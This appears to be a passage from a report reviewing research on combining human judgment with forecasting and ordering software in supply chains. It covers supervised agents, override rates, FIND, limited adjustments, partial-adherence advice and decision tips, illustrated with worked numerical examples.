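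Vendors generally say that people remain in charge of important decisions. Wilson (2026), in *Supply chain agents replace apps as Blue Yonder rethinks work*, reports that the supply-chain software vendor Blue Yonder calls its agents "supervised". Gieger and Metzger (2026), in *How using autonomous AI in supply chains can build economic resilience*, describe agents that detect a disruption, compare the options and respond within set limits, while people validate "critical decisions". They say this cycle used to take days and can now take minutes. Metzger is an executive at SAP, which also sells such software.

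Each company must still determine which decisions are critical. A limit on order value is easy to program, but a small order can also be critical if a factory cannot run without the part. *SupChain-Bench* (Guan, Liu and Cao) found substantial gaps in how reliably language models carried out supply-chain tasks with many steps, so a person who approves only the last step may miss an error in an earlier one.

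There seem to be no published figures on how often planners approve, change or reject what these agents propose. Anyone reporting such figures would need to specify whether they cover all orders or only those that planners review. Suppose an agent prepares 1,000 orders a week, and 950 fall below the approval limit and go out automatically. Planners review the other 50 and change 10, so the override rate is 20% of reviewed orders but 1% of all orders. If the company then raises the limit so that planners review only 20 orders and change 4, the first rate stays at 20% but the second falls to 0.4%. That fall would look like growing trust in the agent, but it would happen only because planners reviewed fewer orders.

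## Which ways of dividing the work have been tested?

Planners who approve an agent's orders or edit a system forecast start from a finished number. A company can also divide the work by asking planners only for new information and letting the software calculate the order, by allowing small changes but not large ones, or by choosing recommendations that still work when staff follow only some of them. Researchers have tested most of these arrangements on students and online participants, and a few on people doing their own jobs.

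### Asking for the news instead of the forecast

In the car-parts trial where merchants' changes raised profit by 4.92%, the merchants changed the forecast and an algorithm decided what to stock. But a merchant who sets a whole forecast also has to interpret the sales history, and can misread it.

In *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021) compared asking people for a complete forecast with asking how much the algorithm should adjust its forecast for information that only the person has used. The algorithm takes the answer as an input and makes the final prediction. The researchers proved in a mathematical model that asking for the adjustment leads to more accurate predictions when people make random errors. Experiments with students and workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online job site, supported this.

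Suppose private news typically moves demand for the cattle medicine by 20 packs (one standard deviation). A planner judges the effect of the news with a random error of 10 packs and interprets the sales history with a separate random error of 15 packs. If the company asks only about the news, only the first error reaches the algorithm. A full forecast would include both errors, with a combined standard deviation of about 18 packs.

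An algorithm that has learned the size of these errors can weight each answer correctly. Its remaining error about the effect of the news is then about 9 packs if the planner estimates only that effect, 13 if the planner gives a full forecast, and 20 if the planner gives no input.

The advantage disappears if the planner is perfectly consistent, because the algorithm can then work out how the planner interprets the sales history and remove that part. It also shrinks when the news is hard to judge. If the planner's error in judging the news were 30 packs instead of 10, the remaining error would be about 17 packs with either question.

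With a similar aim, Balakrishnan and colleagues steered people towards changing a prediction only because of private information, but their participants made the final prediction themselves. Here the algorithm makes the final prediction, so it can give less weight to news from a planner who usually exaggerates.

Companies that already collect full forecasts can still use them selectively. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) describes a method that groups cases that no model of a given type can distinguish. Within each group, it checks whether the person's forecasts rise and fall with the outcomes. If they do, the person has information that the models don't capture, and the method fits a simple formula to predict the outcome from the person's forecast.

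For example, suppose that in months when the system forecast 100 packs, demand averaged 97 if the planner had forecast 90 and 112 if the planner had forecast 120. The next time the system forecasts 100 and the planner forecasts 120, the software should change the planner's figure to 112. In another group of products, demand may average 100 whatever the planner forecasts, so the software can ignore the planner. The method can also use free text, such as a planner's notes.

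Whether human judgment improves a forecast can depend on how a company combines it with the software's predictions. Brau, Aloysius and Siemsen (2023), in *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain*, propose Human-Guided Learning, which trains a model by repeatedly weighting people's judgments together with the model's predictions. It was more accurate than four established methods: letting people adjust the forecast, correcting their judgments statistically, combining their forecasts with the software's, and using their judgments as a model input. It performed about as well as a fifth method, integrative judgment learning, and in some circumstances better.

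### Turning a manager's forecast into an order

A manager with good information can still place a poor order, because the right quantity also depends on costs and on how uncertain demand remains. In *Managerial Insight and “Optimal” Algorithms*, Flicker proposes a method called FIND (Forecast to Individualized Normative Distribution), in which the manager provides only a forecast. The method uses the record of past forecasts to work out how likely each level of demand is, given the manager's forecast.

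A simplified version for the cattle medicine, with invented figures, would work like this:

1. The company collects the manager's past forecasts and the demand that followed. Both averaged 100 packs. But when the manager forecast 10 packs above or below 100, demand was on average only 5 packs above or below it.
2. The manager hears about a large tender and forecasts 140.
3. The software corrects this to 100 + 0.5 × 40 = 120.
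4. Past demand varied around the corrected forecasts with a standard deviation of 12 packs, so the software expects the same this month.
5. The costs of shortage and surplus call for a 75% chance of meeting all demand, so the software orders 120 + 0.674 × 12, or about 128 packs.

If the company ignored the manager, it would order the usual 113 packs, at an expected cost of about 59 in shortages and surpluses. If it accepted the 140 and added the usual safety margin of 13, it would order 153, at an expected cost of about 66. The order of 128 has an expected cost of about 31. The manager's news is therefore valuable, but ignoring it would cost less than taking it at face value.

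FIND outperformed every other ordering method in Flicker's eight experiments across a broad range of conditions. According to *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, the alternatives included people's own orders and algorithmic benchmarks. FIND worked equally well whether participants' information came from images, colours and tones or from numbers. This is encouraging for planners who have a feeling about the market that they can't put into words, because FIND only requires them to give a number.

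A simpler approach is to ask the person for each part of the calculation. Lee and Siemsen (2017) ran three laboratory experiments in which people either placed an order directly or separately gave a forecast, an estimate of its uncertainty and a service level. Splitting the decision could improve performance, but it was not always better when demand was very uncertain or the best service level was below 50%. It might therefore suit the cattle medicine, whose best service level is 75%, but not a product with the two costs swapped, whose best service level would be 25%.

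People who give the parts separately must also judge their own uncertainty. If a planner thinks the standard deviation is 10 packs when it is really 20, the calculated order falls from 113 to 107, even if the forecast and service level are right. FIND avoids this by measuring the uncertainty from the manager's record.

Breaking up the task can help with adjustments too. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, cites a study by Webby and others in which people judged the size of adjustments more accurately after the researchers divided the judgment into easier tasks. For a promotion, a planner might separately estimate how much the previous promotion added to sales and how the next one differs. According to the review, most of this evidence comes from laboratories.

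### Letting people make small changes

Other arrangements leave people some control over the final number. In the 2018 experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants predicted high-school students' percentile ranks on a mathematics test and earned a bonus for accuracy. They could rely on their own forecasts or use a statistical model, which they were told was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

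In the first study, with 288 people in a university laboratory, 32% chose the model when they could not change its forecasts. The share rose to 76% when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and to 73% when they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts. The second study, with 816 people online, tested how much freedom people needed. 47% chose the model when they could not change its forecasts, compared with 71% when they could change each forecast by up to 5 or 10 percentiles, and 68% when the limit was 2.

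This desire for control may depend little on whether the forecasts come from a model or a person. In a related experiment, letting people make small changes to the forecasts raised the share who chose the model's from 46% to 69%, and the share who chose another person's from 21% to 41%.

More acceptance led to better results here because people who rejected the model used their own, much worse forecasts. The changes themselves often made the model's forecasts worse. In the third study, 818 people made ten forecasts by an assigned method, saw their results and chose a method for ten more:

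| Method chosen for the second ten forecasts | Mean error (percentiles) |
|---|---|
| Model, with changes of up to 10 percentiles | 17.90 |
| Model, with no changes | 18.20 |
| Model, with unlimited changes | 20.25 |
| Own forecasts only | 24.50 |

The small difference between the first two rows could be due to chance. The larger gaps may partly reflect differences between the people, since they chose their own method. But the researchers randomly offered people either limited or unlimited changes, and those offered limited changes made smaller errors. People who used the limited version were also about as satisfied as those who could make any change.

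Limiting planners to forecast changes of, say, 10% would do little to increase use of the software, because most planners already start from the system forecast. It would mainly take away freedom that planners now have, whereas nobody in these experiments had to give any up. Participants also had no private information, such as knowledge of an upcoming promotion. If a promotion will add 30 packs to sales of the cattle medicine, a planner who can change the forecast by only 10 packs has to leave it 20 packs too low.

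In the four supply-chain companies that Fildes and colleagues studied, large adjustments tended to help and small ones often did harm. A limit on the size of adjustments would therefore block many of the useful ones and still allow the small ones. It may be better to limit the number of adjustments, as the Chinese vending-machine retailer did when it let workers cut two orders per machine. A planner with important news could still make a large change.

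People can also keep control by choosing among several good plans. The special issue's editors describe a program that let San Francisco school district officials explore thousands of near-optimal sets of school start times, weighing transport costs against policy limits and people's preferences. The resulting schedule saved $5 million a year. A distribution planner could compare delivery schedules the same way, but doing so for hundreds of daily orders would take too long.

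### Using workers' forecasts as a starting point

Workers might follow an algorithm more readily if it used their own forecasts. Kohei Kawaguchi tested this with a company that runs drinks vending machines around Tokyo. Each week, an algorithm recommended which drinks to stock in each machine, then updated its estimates from that week's sales. In one version, workers predicted how well new products would sell, and the algorithm used their predictions as its starting estimates.

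Suppose a worker expects a new iced tea to sell 30 cans a week, and the algorithm gives this prediction the same weight as four weeks of sales. If the tea actually sells 18 cans a week, the algorithm's estimate falls to 24 after four weeks and to 21 after twelve, which limits the damage from the high prediction. The error could last longer if the worker's prediction is too low, because the algorithm may never recommend the tea and so would have no sales data to correct the estimate.

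The algorithm increased revenue in simulations but not in the field experiment, because most workers ignored its advice, according to the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (2023). Workers were only slightly more likely to follow the advice when the algorithm used their forecasts. This effect was larger for more experienced workers and where sales were more volatile.

An earlier summary, HKUST (2022), reports that workers gave the extra work as their main reason for not following the advice, even though they had incentives to increase sales. High-performing workers were more likely than others to ignore the ordinary advice, but more likely to follow it when the algorithm used their forecasts. The overall effect was small, possibly because consulting workers does not make it quicker to change the drinks in a machine.

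### Advice for people who will follow only part of it

Most recommendation software calculates the best plan on the assumption that people will carry it out in full. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, instead look for the recommendation that works best when people follow it only some of the time. In their model, people follow the advice with a certain probability and otherwise do what they usually do:

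actual behaviour = adherence × recommended plan + (1 − adherence) × usual practice

Suppose a store manager usually orders a week's ready meals on Monday and earns a profit of 100. The software finds that ordering half on Monday and the rest on Thursday would reduce waste and raise profit to 110. But the manager is not used to ordering on Thursdays. If the manager halves Monday's order and then forgets the second one, the shelves will be empty by the weekend and profit will be only 40.

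If the manager follows each step half the time, the expected profit is:

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (0.5 × 110 + 0.5 × 40) = 87.5

The store would have earned more without any advice. Suppose the software instead recommends a slightly smaller order on Monday and nothing on Thursday, which earns 104 in profit if followed. A manager who follows this advice half the time earns 102 on average. The two-step plan is the better recommendation only if the manager follows each step more than about 91% of the time.

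Grand-Clément and Pauphilet give an abstract example with the same structure. Usual practice is worth 0.50 and the full plan 0.55, but following each step half the time is worth only 0.275. They prove that, for any level of partial adherence, there are situations in which recommending the ideal plan causes an arbitrarily large loss compared with usual practice. Software that takes partial adherence into account avoids this loss because it can recommend usual practice when nothing else would be better.

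Partly following the software's plan can also help if the plan and the usual practice have flaws that offset each other, but not if the plan is already the best possible one.

The size of the danger depends on how people deviate from the plan. If the store manager follows the whole plan in half of the weeks and ignores it in the others, the average profit is 105, and the two-step plan is good advice after all. The adherence rate is 50% in both cases, so a company would also need to know whether people who follow the first step usually complete the second. The researchers' result for random deviations assumes that people decide separately at each step whether to follow the plan.

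The evidence for this method comes from theory and simulations. The closest workplace test is Alibaba's packing trial, in which the software recommended a larger box when packers were likely to switch to one anyway. That trial adjusted single instructions, not plans with several steps.

### Giving people one good tip

Software can also teach people a better way of working while leaving every decision to them. *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri, 2021) presents an algorithm that uses records of people's decisions to find the single rule most likely to improve them. It first estimates the value of each possible action in each situation, including the action's later effects. It then calculates how much people would gain from following each simple rule and chooses the rule with the largest total gain.

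This can favour a rule that applies only occasionally. Suppose that each month one rule would prevent 200 pointless small adjustments that cost the company 1 each, while another would correct 15 promotion forecasts whose errors cost it 40 each. The first rule would change many more decisions, but the second would save 600 instead of 200.

The researchers tested their tips on Amazon Mechanical Turk in a game where each participant managed a virtual kitchen. A chef, a sous-chef and a server had to chop, cook and plate four burgers as quickly as possible. Participants saw the algorithm's tip, a tip that earlier players had chosen, a tip based on the most frequent differences from ideal play, or no tip.

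In the standard game, which 1,317 people played, those given the algorithm's tip finished their last round in 22.5 steps on average, significantly faster than any other group. The fastest possible finish was 20 steps. The harder version, which 1,011 people played, removed the chef after two rounds. The algorithm's tip was then "Server should cook twice", even though the server was slow at cooking. Of the participants given this tip, 19% found the fastest solution by the last round, compared with under 1% in each of the other groups.

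The tip that participants followed most often came from earlier players, who suggested that the server should cook once. Participants followed it because it seemed sensible, but it ruled out the fastest solution, so a company that chose tips by how many people followed them would have picked the wrong one. Another tip, "Sous-chef should plate twice", was part of the fastest solution but still made people slower, probably because it concerned the end of the game and did not address the delay in cooking.

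Participants also needed practice before they trusted the algorithm's tip. The share who followed it more than doubled over four rounds, and some said they had ignored it until their own approach failed. Planners who forecast monthly would get this practice much more slowly. Demand planning also has no known best solution to learn from, though the researchers suggest using the records of high-performing workers instead.

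### What each arrangement needs

| Arrangement | What it depends on | Who has tried it |
|---|---|---|
| Person states only the effect of private information | Knowing what the software already uses | Students and online participants |
| FIND | Past forecasts by the same person, and the demand that followed | Participants in experiments |
| Small permitted changes | A system forecast that misses little important news | Laboratory and online participants |
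| Workers' forecasts as starting values | Regular sales results and workers' cooperation | Vending-machine workers |
| Advice that allows for partial adherence | Records of usual practice and of which advice people follow | Nobody at work; theory and simulations only |
| Short tips | Records of decisions and results, and time to practise | Online participants |

None of these tests seems to have involved working demand planners. The car-parts merchants come closest, but they could change the whole forecast, and the algorithm did not correct their changes for past errors.

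Staff turnover is a particular problem for FIND. In the cattle medicine example, the software has learned to halve the manager's departures from 100. If a new manager with accurate forecasts takes over, the software will still turn a correct 140 into 120 until it has learned to trust the new manager's forecasts. Asking about private information is less vulnerable to turnover if the company records the reason along with the number. After several entries such as "tender won, 30 packs", the company can calculate how much tenders usually add, regardless of who made the entries.

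FIND also needs records of demand, not just sales. If it orders 128 packs when customers want 140, sales of 128 make the manager's correct forecast look too high, and the software gives the manager's forecasts less weight next time.

Dishonest forecasts are harder to correct when the motive changes. If a sales manager always forecasts 10% too low to get an easy target, the software can learn to add the difference. If the manager does this only in months when a bonus is at stake, the software will correct too little in those months and too much in the others, unless it knows when the bonuses are due. If the manager gives a reason for a forecast, such as a tender, the company can check afterwards whether there was one.
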